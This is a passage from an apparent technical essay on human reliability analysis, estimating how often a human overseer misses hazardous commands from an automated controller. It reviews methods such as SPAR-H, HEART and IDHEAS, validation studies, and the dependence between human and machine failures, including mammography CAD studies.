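For the overseer this is 0.4 ÷ 1.39, or about 0.29. The correction keeps the probability below 1, however large the multiplier, because it multiplies the odds of failure instead of the probability. A nominal HEP of 0.01 means odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 40 makes the odds 40 to 99, which is a probability of 40 in 139.

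SPAR-H's documents differ on when to apply the correction. The 2005 worksheets require it when three or more factors are unfavourable, as they are here. Whaley and colleagues describe it as a fix for products greater than 1, so by their account the overseer's HEP would stay at 0.4.

Under both rules, worse conditions can produce a lower HEP. Suppose an overseer had barely adequate time and little training, each with a multiplier of 10, but no other problems. The product would be exactly 1, and neither rule would call for the correction. If the overseer were also under high stress, the product would rise to 2, both rules would call for the correction, and the HEP would fall from 1 to 0.67. An analyst can avoid this by using the correction every time.

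The action adds little to the overseer's total HEP. The analyst has reserved enough time for pressing the button, so stress is the only factor that applies, and the HEP for the action is 0.002. The total for diagnosis and action together is still about 0.29.

This figure goes into the fault tree, where combining it with the alarm's PFD of 0.01 gives a failure probability of about 0.30. The plant would therefore suffer harm three times as often as the target allows.

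Analysts can disagree about whether to apply all three multipliers. Whaley and colleagues warn against counting one influence under several factors. If the overseer is stressed only because time is short, the analyst should leave out the stress multiplier, which lowers the HEP for the diagnosis to about 0.2. If the complexity matters only because it makes the diagnosis take longer, the analyst should leave out that multiplier too, which lowers the HEP to 0.1. Careful analysts could therefore report anything from 0.1 to 0.4 for the same overseer. Disagreements like this are one reason researchers have run validation studies of the methods.

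### Getting back within the budget

The overseer and the alarm share a budget of 0.1, which leaves about 0.09 for the overseer. The next table shows how several design changes affect the diagnosis HEP, with and without the correction.

| Conditions after the change | Combined multiplier | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 40 | 0.400 | 0.288 |
| Ordinary stress | 20 | 0.200 | 0.168 |
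| Simpler diagnosis | 20 | 0.200 | 0.168 |
| Ordinary stress and simpler diagnosis | 10 | 0.100 | 0.092 |
| Some spare time | 4 | 0.040 | 0.039 |

Of these changes, only spare time meets the budget. Removing both the stress and the complexity narrowly misses it, even before the analyst adds the small probability of an error in pressing the button. A highly experienced overseer with a very good display would also narrowly miss it, since each only halves the HEP. With some spare time, the person and the alarm together would fail about 5% of the time. Harm would then occur about 0.0005 times a year, half the target.

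A designer can create spare time by having the controller hold each command longer before executing it, if the process can tolerate the delay. An earlier alarm would also help, as would anything that shortens the diagnosis, such as putting the relevant readings next to the alarm. Whaley and colleagues include gathering information, talking to coworkers and getting permission in the time required. If the overseer has to telephone a manager before cancelling a command, dropping that rule might be the easiest improvement.

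However, the tenfold gain comes from crossing the threshold between two categories. In SPAR-H, time counts as "nominal" once there is a small margin beyond what the task requires, so a few extra minutes could cut the calculated HEP by a factor of ten. Whaley and colleagues warn analysts about such threshold effects and doubt that anyone can separate the categories sharply. A designer should want a margin large enough that a modest error in the time estimate would not change the rating.

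Better procedures are harder to assess because the sources disagree about how much they reduce the HEP. SPAR-H gives credit for procedures that help operators diagnose a fault or keep the plant safe without a full diagnosis. Boring and Blackman list the multiplier as 0.5, but Whaley and colleagues write that the credit reduces the HEP by a factor of ten. The overseer would meet the budget with the factor of ten, while the 0.5 multiplier would give an HEP of about 0.17. Whaley and colleagues agree that the credit should be exceptional, and they want clear evidence that the procedures speed up a diagnosis that would otherwise be difficult.

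### Methods that start from the context

THERP, HEART and SPAR-H all start with a task or type of activity and then adjust for the conditions. Later methods give a larger role to the conditions and to the ways thinking can fail.

Erik Hollnagel published the Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) in 1998. In its basic form, the analyst rates nine features of the working conditions. The ratings determine which of four modes of control the person is likely to be in, from "strategic" (most control) to "scrambled" (least), and each mode has a range of failure probabilities. A person who reacts to whatever is most noticeable, with little planning, is in the "opportunistic" mode, which has a range of 0.01 to 0.5. The hurried overseer could easily be in this mode, but its range extends far above and below a budget of 0.09. In CREAM's extended form, the analyst narrows the estimate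 by identifying whether the likely failure is one of observation, interpretation, planning or execution.

Analysts using A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), developed for the NRC, look for unusual situations in which a competent person would probably make a mistake. They start with the expected course of an accident and search for deviations that would mislead the operators. They then ask experts how likely an error would be in each situation, instead of taking a nominal rate from a table.

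This could change how a designer sees the overseer's average. Suppose that the design change has brought the HEP down to 0.04 for most hazardous commands. In 5% of cases, though, a frozen display makes the hazardous command look routine, and the overseer misses it nine times in ten. The overall miss probability is:

0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.083

The overseer would still be within the budget, but more than half of the misses would come from that 5% of cases. More spare time would do little to prevent them, so the designer would do better to make the display show that it has frozen.

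The NRC's newest family of methods is the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS). The version for assessing events and plant conditions, IDHEAS-ECA, dates from 2019, and the agency has explored using it in place of SPAR-H. NRC guidance divides a human action into five functions: detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams. The analyst identifies how each function could fail and what would make that failure more likely, and software then calculates the HEP. This distinguishes an overseer who misses the alarm from one who notices it but wrongly decides that the command is safe. SPAR-H puts both errors under diagnosis, although they call for different remedies.

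IDHEAS-ECA also treats time differently. It estimates the probability that the time a person needs will exceed the time available, and combines this with the probability of a cognitive failure:

HEP = 1 − (1 − probability of running out of time) × (1 − probability of cognitive failure)

Suppose overseers take 20 minutes on average to make the diagnosis, and their times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. Half of them will run out of time if they have 20 minutes, about 16% if they have 25, and about 2% if they have 30. The risk falls gradually as the available time increases, without SPAR-H's sudden tenfold drop.

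The comparison also gives reason to doubt SPAR-H's figure for barely adequate time. Whaley and colleagues suggest estimating the minimum time required from the performance of a better-than-average operator. An average operator would then often fail to finish in barely adequate time, yet the multiplier of 10 on its own gives an HEP of only 0.1. If a good overseer needs 20 minutes, the HEP of 0.29 could be too low.

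### Where the base rates come from

The calculation for the overseer used four SPAR-H constants, and Boring and Blackman trace all of them to THERP:

| SPAR-H constant | Origin in THERP |
|---|---|
| Nominal diagnosis HEP of 0.01 | Control-room staff diagnosing an abnormal event within 30 minutes |
| Multiplier of 10 for barely adequate time | The same diagnosis within 20 minutes, with a rate of 0.1 |
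| Multiplier of 2 for high stress | Skilled staff doing step-by-step tasks under a heavy load |
| Multiplier of 2 for moderate complexity | Responding to four alarms at once, with twice the error rate for three |

The 30-minute figure follows a rule of thumb about how long control-room operators should have before they must act. The complexity multiplier has a weaker basis because THERP does not treat complexity as a factor. SPAR-H's developers used the number of simultaneous alarms as a substitute. They matched the corresponding error rates to SPAR-H's action HEPs, then used the same multiplier for diagnosis.

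None of these entries describes a person deciding whether an automated controller has issued a hazardous command. The figure of 0.29 therefore comes from applying the error rates of nuclear control-room staff to a different job. Analysts who extend the methods to people working with AI advisers have to extrapolate in a similar way.

Some of SPAR-H's other constants have no source in THERP. Boring and Blackman report that the developers relied on expert judgement for many of the multipliers that lower the HEP under good conditions, such as those for a highly experienced operator and a good display. For fitness for duty, the developers found little evidence for distinguishing levels of impairment. They first applied a cautious multiplier of 25 to anyone unfit. Later they set the HEP of an unfit person to 1 and added a multiplier of 5 for degraded fitness, which is somewhat higher than the value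 in HEART.

Error estimates for extreme stress are also weak. For diagnosis, THERP gives an HEP of 0.25, while SPAR-H's multiplier of 5 gives 0.05. There is little evidence to decide between them, because researchers cannot ethically expose people to that much stress in an experiment.

Boring and Blackman also acknowledge that the factors may not combine by multiplying and may not be independent of one another. Multiplying by 2 for stress and by 2 again for complexity assumes that an overseer who faces both is four times as likely to err as one who faces neither. The real effect could be larger or smaller, and Boring and Blackman call for more research on it.

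SPAR-H's constants trace back to THERP, whose tables combine limited data with a great deal of judgement by their authors. Williams drew HEART's multipliers from published ergonomics research, but each analyst has to judge the proportions. Newer methods also rely on judgement. Xing, Parry and colleagues (2017) set out a version of IDHEAS in which analysts follow decision trees to an HEP that experts had estimated.

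Expert judgement can be collected systematically. In the 1980s the NRC sponsored research on obtaining HEPs from experts, and one study evaluated two techniques. In direct estimation, experts state a probability for each error. In paired comparisons, they say which of two errors is more likely, and analysts turn many such answers into a scale. Comparing two errors is easier than putting a probability on either, but analysts must already know the rates of a few errors on the scale to convert it into probabilities.

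Uncertainty about base rates affects some of the controller designer's decisions more than others. If SPAR-H's nominal rate for diagnosis were twice as high, at 0.02, the present design would look even worse, with a corrected HEP of about 0.45. The version with spare time would still just meet the budget, with an HEP of about 0.08. If the true rate were three times as high, even that version would exceed the budget. The designer would still have as strong a case for giving the overseer more time, but could no longer claim that the change was enough.

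## How accurate are the estimates, and how low may they go?

With some spare time for the diagnosis, the overseer's calculated HEP was 0.04. The person's budget with the alarm in place is about 0.09, a little over twice that estimate. Whether this margin is enough depends on how far such estimates usually are from the truth. Several research groups have tried to measure this by comparing analysts' estimates either with errors that people actually made or with one another.

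### Estimates against recorded errors

Barry Kirwan, a British human reliability specialist, ran the best-known test of accuracy in the 1990s. According to *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008), he took 30 errors from a database of human performance. For 29 of them, the database gave a rate observed in a working plant or a simulator. Thirty experienced analysts then estimated the rates within two days, ten using THERP, ten using HEART and ten using JHEDI, a quick screening method from the British nuclear industry.

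On average, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the recorded rate. Individual analysts ranged from 60% to 87%, according to *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*, and the estimates of 23 of the 30 had a statistically significant correlation with the recorded rates. JHEDI gave the most pessimistic results, followed by HEART and then THERP. *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009) reports that no method outperformed the others. The analysts judged their own accuracy poorly, with only a 23% overlap between perceived and actual accuracy. They were overconfident about as often as they were underconfident.

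A factor of ten is a generous standard. An estimate of 0.01 passes if the true rate is between 0.001 and 0.1, so an analyst who estimated 0.01 for every task could have passed on many ordinary ones. The correlations are better evidence of skill, because giving the same estimate for every task could not have produced them.

If the true miss probability were ten times the estimate of 0.04, the controller's overseer would miss 40% of hazardous commands. Harm would then occur about 0.004 times a year, four times as often as the target allows. To meet the target despite a tenfold underestimate, the designer would need an estimate of 0.009 or lower. HSE regards 0.01 as the best an operator can achieve, so no credible estimate for this overseer could be that low.

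Kirwan's tasks also differed from the overseer's. They were mostly practised, rule-following work such as maintenance, and largely left out accident diagnosis, which accounts for nearly all of the overseer's HEP. Kirwan found that THERP's users had trouble treating diagnostic tasks consistently and HEART's users varied in which generic task description they chose.

Maguire used HEART to estimate error rates for aircrew who were landing, hovering or in transit. Maguire compared these estimates with rates calculated from US Army safety records, and adjusted the recorded rates because crews under-report errors that cause no incident. The estimates were again within a factor of ten of the adjusted rates. This is some evidence that a method built for nuclear plants can work in other industries, although the result depends partly on the size of the adjustment.

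### Analysts against one another

Analysts diverged much further in an earlier exercise at Ispra, Italy, where the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 15 teams study work on the feedwater systems of a German reactor. The organisers began with routine testing and maintenance, then removed possible causes of disagreement one at a time.

At first, each team used its own methods and assumptions, and divided the work so differently that nobody could usefully compare the results. The organisers then told every team to analyse the same two errors, mainly with THERP and the Success Likelihood Index Methodology (SLIM), in which experts judge how much each working condition affects performance. The HEPs still varied widely. Finally, the organisers gave the teams a single error, failing to notice that part of a check valve had not closed, and specified everything except the calculation.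 The spread narrowed but remained considerable, because teams using THERP looked up different tables, or different rows of the same table.

Boring and colleagues report that many of the human error probabilities (HEPs) differed by several orders of magnitude, even after the organisers removed differences in how teams modelled the task. THERP was the most consistent method. Its agreement with SLIM is weak evidence for either method, because some teams used THERP's figures to calibrate SLIM. Analysing the task in more detail did not help much, and the teams that divided it into the smallest steps tended to overlook its most important errors.

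The Ispra teams also analysed a loss of outside electrical power, in which operators had 40 minutes before the water in the steam generators fell to a critical level. Many teams used the Human Cognitive Reliability model (HCR), which derives an HEP from the time available, and the HCR results varied more than those from THERP. ONR advises its inspectors to be cautious about time-response curves in general, because researchers have invalidated them in at least two cases. THERP's diagnosis rates also depend only on time.

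The organisers had no record of real errors to compare with the estimates, so the exercise measured the teams' consistency but not their accuracy. It also compared single figures without uncertainty ranges, so some disagreements may have been smaller than they looked. The disagreements still matter because a designer usually has only one analysis to work from. ONR expects that a second analyst could repeat a calculation and get a similar result, and the Ispra teams did not meet that standard.

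### Predictions for crews in a simulator

The International HRA Empirical Study came closer to the overseer's job, because it tested predictions about trained crews responding to accidents. The NRC and its partners observed fourteen crews from a working pressurised water reactor in a research simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Without knowing the results, HRA teams from several countries predicted how the crews would perform, each applying its own method to the same list of human actions.

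The NRC lists nine actions from a steam generator tube rupture, in which reactor coolant leaks into the steam system. It lists four more from a loss of feedwater, which takes away the normal means of removing heat from the reactor.

Fourteen crews are too few to measure the rate of a rare error. If an action had a true HEP of 0.01, there would be an 87% chance that all fourteen crews succeeded. The researchers therefore compared failure counts and also checked whether the analysts had correctly predicted which actions would be difficult and which conditions would make them so.

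According to *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, the human error probabilities were too low in one accident scenario and too high in another, and the results were spread over nearly three orders of magnitude. Designers can't correct errors in both directions by multiplying every estimate by a standard safety factor, because a factor large enough to fix the worst underestimates would make the overestimates too high to be useful. The quality of an analysis depended largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience, because the methods gave too little guidance on how to examine a scenario.

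At Halden it was hard to tell whether a weakness lay in the method or in how a team applied it. The NRC sponsored a follow-up in the United States to address such limitations, again comparing predictions with the performance of real crews. Of the nine teams, two used ATHEANA, two used SPAR-H, two used a shortened form of THERP, and two used a set of methods from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry. Teams using the same method could still disagree, because each had to decide what would make a scenario difficult.

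Kirwan's analysts probably did better because their task was easier. They estimated rates for clearly described, mostly routine errors, while the Halden teams had to anticipate how a crew would understand an unfolding accident. Recognising a hazardous command is closer to what the Halden crews had to do, so an estimate of how often an overseer will fail to recognise one could realistically be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

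### Limits on very low claims

Errors in individual HEPs compound when an analyst multiplies them. Suppose an accident requires three people to fail, each with an HEP of 0.01. If their failures are independent, the joint probability is one in a million. But if each HEP is ten times too low, the true figure is one in a thousand. Nuclear regulators and their advisers have responded by limiting how small a joint probability an analyst may claim.

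In Britain, the restriction is called a human performance limiting value (HPLV). ONR gives two reasons for it. First, a heavy workload or a poor safety culture can make everyone in a team less reliable, even if no error directly causes another. Second, when the calculated probability of foreseen errors is very small, unforeseen errors may make up most of the risk.

Analysts apply the HPLV last, after adjusting the HEPs for dependence, and ONR does not let them use it in place of that adjustment. ONR also advises inspectors to look closely at any single or combined HEP below 0.00001. A licensee can still claim such a value, but it should be able to show that it has studied working conditions and dependence across the whole sequence, considered reasonable ways to reduce the risk, and not relied on people where engineered protection would be better.

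In the US, the NRC's guide to good practices, NUREG-1792, similarly suggests that the joint probability of all the human errors in one accident sequence should not fall below about 0.00001, because analysts cannot rule out rare common causes that their models omit, such as an operator having a heart attack. EPRI's later work on minimum values allows a limit of 0.000001 for sequences in which the errors depend very little on one another.

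These floors can distort a plant's risk ranking. Suppose that, after some initial fault, equipment failures lead to an accident with a probability of 0.001. Human errors could also cause it in 500 different combinations, each with a calculated probability of 0.0000001. Human error then contributes about 5% of the total. If the analyst raises every combination to a floor of 0.00001, human error's share rises to 83%. A manager who trusted the second result might spend the safety budget on retraining while a bad valve stayed in service. A floor also gives the same probability to every combination below it, even if their calculated probabilities differ, so the manager can no longer see which are the most likely.

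Jain (2004), in *Status Report for the ACRS Joint Subcommittees*, circulated a draft of the NRC guidance, written at Sandia, to a committee that advises the NRC. The draft raised a related worry that pessimistic estimates of any kind could keep analysts from finding weaknesses in how a plant operates. It accepted that such estimates may be good enough for some decisions, but called for analyses to be as realistic as the decision requires.

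The ranking that floors erase may not have contained much information. Analysts can easily be wrong by a factor of ten about one error, so a calculated difference between one in a hundred thousand and one in ten million may reflect their judgement more than the plant. Because floors do distort the ranking, analysts should run the calculation both with and without them. A regulator deciding whether the plant is safe enough should rely on the result with the floor, since it allows for causes missing from the model. A designer choosing what to fix should see both results and look closely at any risk that moves up the ranking only because of the floor. Under British principles, licensees are already expected to test how sensitive their results are to assumptions about operators.

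None of these limits helps the controller's designer, who needs an upper bound on the overseer's miss probability to rely on the overseer's budget. HPLVs and joint floors only restrict how low an analyst's estimate may go, and people may still fail more often than estimated. The overseer's estimate of 0.04 is 4,000 times a floor of 0.00001, so the floor would not change it.

### Does a person have an error rate?

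Some critics think better data would not solve the problem. Erik Hollnagel, who developed CREAM, and E. M. Dougherty, who called in 1990 for a new generation of methods, argued that a person has no error rate apart from the situation. In their view, whether people fail depends largely on what they see, what else they have to do and what they are trying to achieve. They therefore objected to methods that start with an error rate for a task and account for the situation only afterwards, by applying multipliers to that rate.

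Adhikari and colleagues add that people sometimes disagree about whether an action was reasonable or an error, and that a sound decision can turn out badly through bad luck. Zimolong, for example, had participants run a simulated factory and counted it as an error if they failed to shut down a machine in time for maintenance. But participants also had an incentive to keep the machine running and finish more parts. Boring and colleagues question whether a deliberate decision to wait belongs in an error rate. The same question would arise if an overseer let a doubtful command through because stopping the plant is expensive, although the vessel would burst whether or not the analyst counted that decision as an error.

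The criticism has spread since then. Read and colleagues (2021), in *State of science: evolving perspectives on human error*, describe doubts about the practical value of human error methods. They also describe a shift in ergonomics from studying how one person uses one machine towards studying whole organisations and their technology.

Defenders reply that a rough number is still useful if it ranks risks roughly correctly and draws attention to weak designs. Bell and Holroyd accept that the early methods neglect context and organisational factors, but consider the methods useful and note that many remain in regular use. When they wrote, few British analysts had adopted the newer, context-based methods. Nobody had validated those methods empirically, so the critics had not yet shown that their alternatives predicted errors any better.

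Kirwan's results support the defenders on one point. Most of the analysts' estimates rose and fell with the recorded rates, so they could usually tell error-prone tasks from reliable ones. The results also count against the most sweeping version of the objection, that error rates have no stability at all, because analysts could not then have predicted them even roughly from written descriptions.

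Zimolong's experiment was a harder test of ranking, because it kept the task the same and varied the conditions. The 48 participants worked under 12 combinations of motivation, task load and information load, and overall they failed 2.9% of the time. SLIM predicted 3.7%, while THERP predicted 1.6% or 2.4%, depending on which of two multipliers the analyst used. All three predictions are close by the standards of the field.

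The judges were much worse at ranking the 12 conditions by difficulty. Their order had a correlation of only 0.38 with the real one, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. They expected task load to matter most, but motivation and information load had larger effects. THERP could not produce separate estimates for the 12 conditions because it did not cover the relevant factors. The judges were not experts in HRA or in the effects of these conditions, so professionals might have done better. Still, the estimates of the average were good and the ranking was poor, the reverse of what the defenders' argument implies.

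Analysts have shown some ability to rank different tasks, which supports using HRA to find the most error-prone jobs in a plant. The controller's designer, however, wants to use the SPAR-H results to compare several improvements to one task, such as more time, less stress or a simpler diagnosis, and the evidence for that kind of ranking is weaker. The designer would do well to test the proposed changes with real overseers before paying for the one with the lowest calculated HEP.

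The Halden results are consistent with the critics' view that context matters more than the methods allow. But a plant with a safety target still needs an estimate of how often its overseer will fail, because the overseer is part of the fault tree whether or not anyone estimates that rate. The most defensible position is that an error rate describes people doing a particular task under particular conditions. ONR likewise requires a licensee who takes an HEP from a database to show that the conditions behind it are sufficiently similar to those in the plant.

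The same restriction applies to an upper bound based on past performance. Suppose that a plant's records show overseers missing 2% of obvious hazardous commands and 30% of subtle ones. If one hazardous command in ten is subtle, the overall miss probability is:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.048

This is well within the budget of 0.09. Now suppose that the plant replaces the controller's software, and half of the hazardous commands become subtle. The overseers are as skilled and attentive as before, and they still miss 2% of one kind and 30% of the other. Their overall miss probability is now:

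0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.16

The old records were accurate, but they came from overseers who were watching a different controller. Collecting more such records would have made the plant more confident in the figure of 0.048 and could not have revealed the change.

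## When may human and machine failure probabilities be multiplied?

Before the plant replaced the controller's software, one hazardous command in ten was subtle, and overseers missed 2% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. An engineer would multiply their average miss probability of 0.048 by the interlock's PFD of 0.01. But the interlock may also do worse on subtle commands, perhaps because they stay just inside its limits. Suppose it lets through 0.4% of the obvious commands and 6.4% of the subtle ones, which still averages 1%. Even with a perfect alarm, the probability that both safeguards fail is:

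0.9 × 0.004 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.064 × 0.3 ≈ 0.002

With one hazardous command a year, harm would occur twice as often as the plant's target allows, even though the interlock and the overseer both meet their budgets. Multiplying their average failure probabilities would have given 0.00048, less than a quarter of the true figure.

### The exact rule

One form of the multiplication is always valid:

P(both fail) = P(interlock fails) × P(overseer misses, given that the interlock has failed)

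Using the overseer's ordinary miss probability as the last term assumes independence. Without independence, the product needs a correction, the covariance, which measures how far two failures tend to occur together:

P(both fail) = P(interlock fails) × P(overseer misses) + covariance

The covariance is zero if the failures are independent, positive if they coincide more often than independent failures would, and negative if they coincide less often. In the example it is about 0.0015, three times the product of the two failure probabilities.

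*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) derives this rule for two redundant paths through a system of AI agents, and points out that dependence has the opposite effect when any single failure is enough to cause trouble. This is the case for the overseer and the alarm, which are joined by an OR gate. If the alarm tends to fail on the same commands that the person would have missed anyway, the two together fail less often than an engineer would calculate by assuming independence. Positive dependence makes failure more likely under an AND gate, the arrangement designers aim for when they add a second safeguard.

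An engineer who knows the two failure probabilities but not how the failures depend on each other can only put bounds on the joint probability. It cannot exceed the smaller of the two, which is the interlock's 0.01 when the overseer's miss probability is 0.1. At that upper bound, the overseer misses every command that the interlock misses, and harm occurs 0.01 times a year, as often as it would without an overseer. Crediting the overseer with any reduction in harm therefore requires evidence or an assumption about dependence.

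### Hard cases

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to build reliable systems from several versions of one program. Separate teams wrote the versions without contact, in the hope that they would make different mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model explained why the versions would still tend to fail together. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews that model and its successors.

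Eckhardt and Lee gave each demand a difficulty, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If two teams really work separately, their programs fail independently on any particular demand, so the chance that both fail on it is its difficulty squared. Averaged over all demands, this becomes:

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between demands. It is zero if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and two programs written in perfect isolation will fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

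The same reasoning applies to two people checking the controller's commands. Suppose that half the hazardous commands are easy to recognise, with a miss probability of 0.01 for each person, and half are hard, with a miss probability of 0.19. Each person misses 10% overall. If they never communicate, the probability that both miss a command is:

0.5 × 0.01² + 0.5 × 0.19² ≈ 0.018

If the two people's misses were independent, the probability of both missing would be 0.01. The actual probability is higher because a miss by the first person makes it more likely that the command is hard. The chance of a hard command is 50% before anyone has looked and 95% after the first person has missed it. This raises the probability that the second person also misses it from 0.1 to 0.18.

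The error can be much larger when failures are concentrated in a few rare demands. In an example from Littlewood and colleagues, every program handles 99% of demands perfectly, and the average failure probability is 0.0058. Squaring this gives about 0.00003, but the true probability that two programs both fail is 0.0037, about 110 times as high. Adding the second program therefore prevents only about a third of the failures. A similar error could arise with a highly reliable overseer if nearly all of the misses came from one unusual kind of command.

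Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to programs written by different methods, for which different demands may be difficult. A person and a machine probably differ in this way too. The joint failure probability is then the product of the two average failure probabilities plus the covariance of the two difficulties across demands, which can be negative. The next table pairs an overseer who misses 1% of easy commands and 19% of hard ones with different second reviewers.

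| Second reviewer | Misses on easy commands | Misses on hard commands | Average | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficulties | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.018 |
| Equally good on both | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Opposite difficulties | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| Different but weaker | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.021 |

Multiplication gives the right answer for the reviewer who is equally good on both kinds of command. An interlock whose relay sometimes sticks, whatever the command, also meets this condition, provided that the fault doesn't affect the overseer. An interlock whose designers set the limits wrongly does not, because it fails on particular commands, and those may well be the ones that people find hard to judge.

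The weakest reviewer in the table has difficulty with different commands than the first reviewer does, but is still a worse addition than a copy of the first. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about choosing methods for writing software, where a manager has to weigh how different two methods are against how good each one is. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues apply a closely related model to methods of finding bugs, where the benefit of combining several also depends on the quality of each and the dependence between them.

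Multiplying the probabilities overstates the risk if the covariance is negative, but Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming this in a real application. Data from one experiment did show a negative correlation, but they regard that case as contrived.

The best-known test of independence is an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who collected 27 versions of a program and ran each on a million test cases. Versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. This result discouraged many American engineers from using multiple versions. But when Knight and Leveson grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, though some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A second safeguard can therefore be well worth having even if the engineer cannot multiply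 its failure probability by that of the first. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence in the system they have built.

### Mammograms and computer prompts

Difficulty is hard to measure for software because few projects can pay for dozens of versions of the same program. It is easier to measure for people because many of them can look at the same case. Lorenzo Strigini, Andrey Povyakalo, Eugenio Alberdi and their colleagues at City University London used this advantage when they applied the idea of difficulty from the software work to breast cancer screening.

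Their data came from a British trial of a computer-aided detection (CAD) tool, which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram with prompts. Fifty professionals, called readers, examined 180 mammograms, including 60 from women with cancer, and decided which patients to recall for further tests. Each reader saw every case once with the prompts and once without. The trial's organisers found that the prompts had no significant effect on the readers' average performance.

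*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the results by cancer difficulty and reader skill. It measured difficulty by the share of readers who missed the cancer without prompts, and skill by how well a reader distinguished cancers from normal cases. It then used regression to estimate how the prompts changed the chance of a correct recall.

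Among the 44 less skilled readers, the prompts raised the detection rate for the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points. Among the six most skilled, they lowered it for the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points, from a starting rate of about 40%. The confidence interval for that drop is wide, from 3.4 to 25.7 points. Povyakalo and colleagues also chose the group boundaries after seeing where the effect changed direction, and they call their analysis exploratory. The finding about the most skilled readers needs confirmation on new readers and cases. But the analysis does show how an average of no effect can hide help for some people and harm to others.

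The tool also tended to fail on the same cancers as the readers. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier ones and only 4 of the 15 difficult ones. Without prompts, the less skilled readers detected 90% of the easier cancers and 29% of the difficult ones. Overall, those readers missed about 25% of the cancers and the tool missed about 32%. If their failures were independent, about 8% of the cancers would be missed by both. If their failures were independent only within each of the two groups of cancers, the figure would be about 14%. The difference between these figures is a rough estimate of the covariance. The paper's counts of correctly marked cancers disagree slightly (41 in one place and 45 in another), and the estimate leaves out any influence of the prompts on the readers.

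Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) had looked for that influence directly in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. They assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included 20 cancers that the tool had missed. Twenty readers examined the cases with the tool's output and detected 52% of the cancers. This rate was so low that the researchers asked another 19 readers to examine the same cases without the output, and they detected 68%.

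| Tool's output for the cancer | Readers correct with the tool | Readers correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Marked in the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 21% | 46% |

In the right-hand column, readers who never saw the tool's output still did worst on the cancers it had left unmarked, which shows the effect of difficulty. The difference between the columns suggests that seeing the output also had an effect, because readers missed 54% of the unmarked cancers without the tool and 79% with it.

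Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. A difference in skill could explain part of the gap, although the group with the tool had twice as many radiologists, which if anything should have helped it. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but the gap remained after the researchers excluded them.

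The readers with the tool had also used it in the earlier trial, where it missed far fewer cancers. Nobody told them that the new cases would be different, and several did not notice. The experiment is therefore unlike ordinary screening, but it resembles the situation of an overseer who has not been told that the automation has become less reliable.

The influence has two plausible explanations. Readers may have searched less thoroughly when the tool marked nothing, or they may have noticed something doubtful and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance. The makers intended the tool only to draw attention to suspicious areas, and under the trial's instructions, readers were to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the tool's output. These precautions did not ensure that the readers' judgement stayed independent of the tool.

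The trial's software dates from the 1990s, and Povyakalo and colleagues caution that even a new release of the same tool might have different effects. But Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, still describe an over-reliance effect in which people searching mammograms make more misses and false alarms when a CAD system fails.

The controller's overseer is exposed to the same influence if the screen shows that the interlock has passed a command. To measure the overseer's miss probability for the fault tree, an analyst would need to run a test that includes commands the interlock wrongly passed, with the screen showing the overseer that they passed.

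Research on joint decisions by people and AI often assumes that the two err independently. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) uses a version of this assumption as an idealised baseline, in which the clinician's judgement is independent of the algorithm's among patients who have a disease, as it might be if neither had seen the other's answer. Eckhardt and Lee's result shows that working separately does not guarantee independent errors. Some cancers are fainter than others, so a clinician and an algorithm could still miss the same ones. Campagner and colleagues' main conclusion, which does not rely on the baseline, is that a person and an algorithm together can outperform either alone, even when the person is biased towards accepting the algorithm's answer, provided that their errors are sufficiently uncorrelated. They illustrate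 this with seven clinical case studies.

### THERP's five levels

Nuclear analysts usually have no data on how often two people fail on the same case, so they estimate the dependence by judgement. THERP defines five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, and SPAR-H uses the same scheme. Each level has a formula for the probability that the second person errs, given that the first has erred. In the table, N is the second person's ordinary HEP. The last two columns apply the formulas to a second reviewer added after the controller's overseer, where both have an HEP of 0.1.

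| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer misses, given that the overseer has | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.100 | 0.010 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.145 | 0.015 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.229 | 0.023 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.550 | 0.055 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.000 | 0.100 |

Under these formulas, it is as if the second reviewer repeats the overseer's error some fraction of the time and otherwise makes a fresh judgement. That fraction is one half under high dependence, one seventh under moderate dependence, and one twentieth under low dependence.

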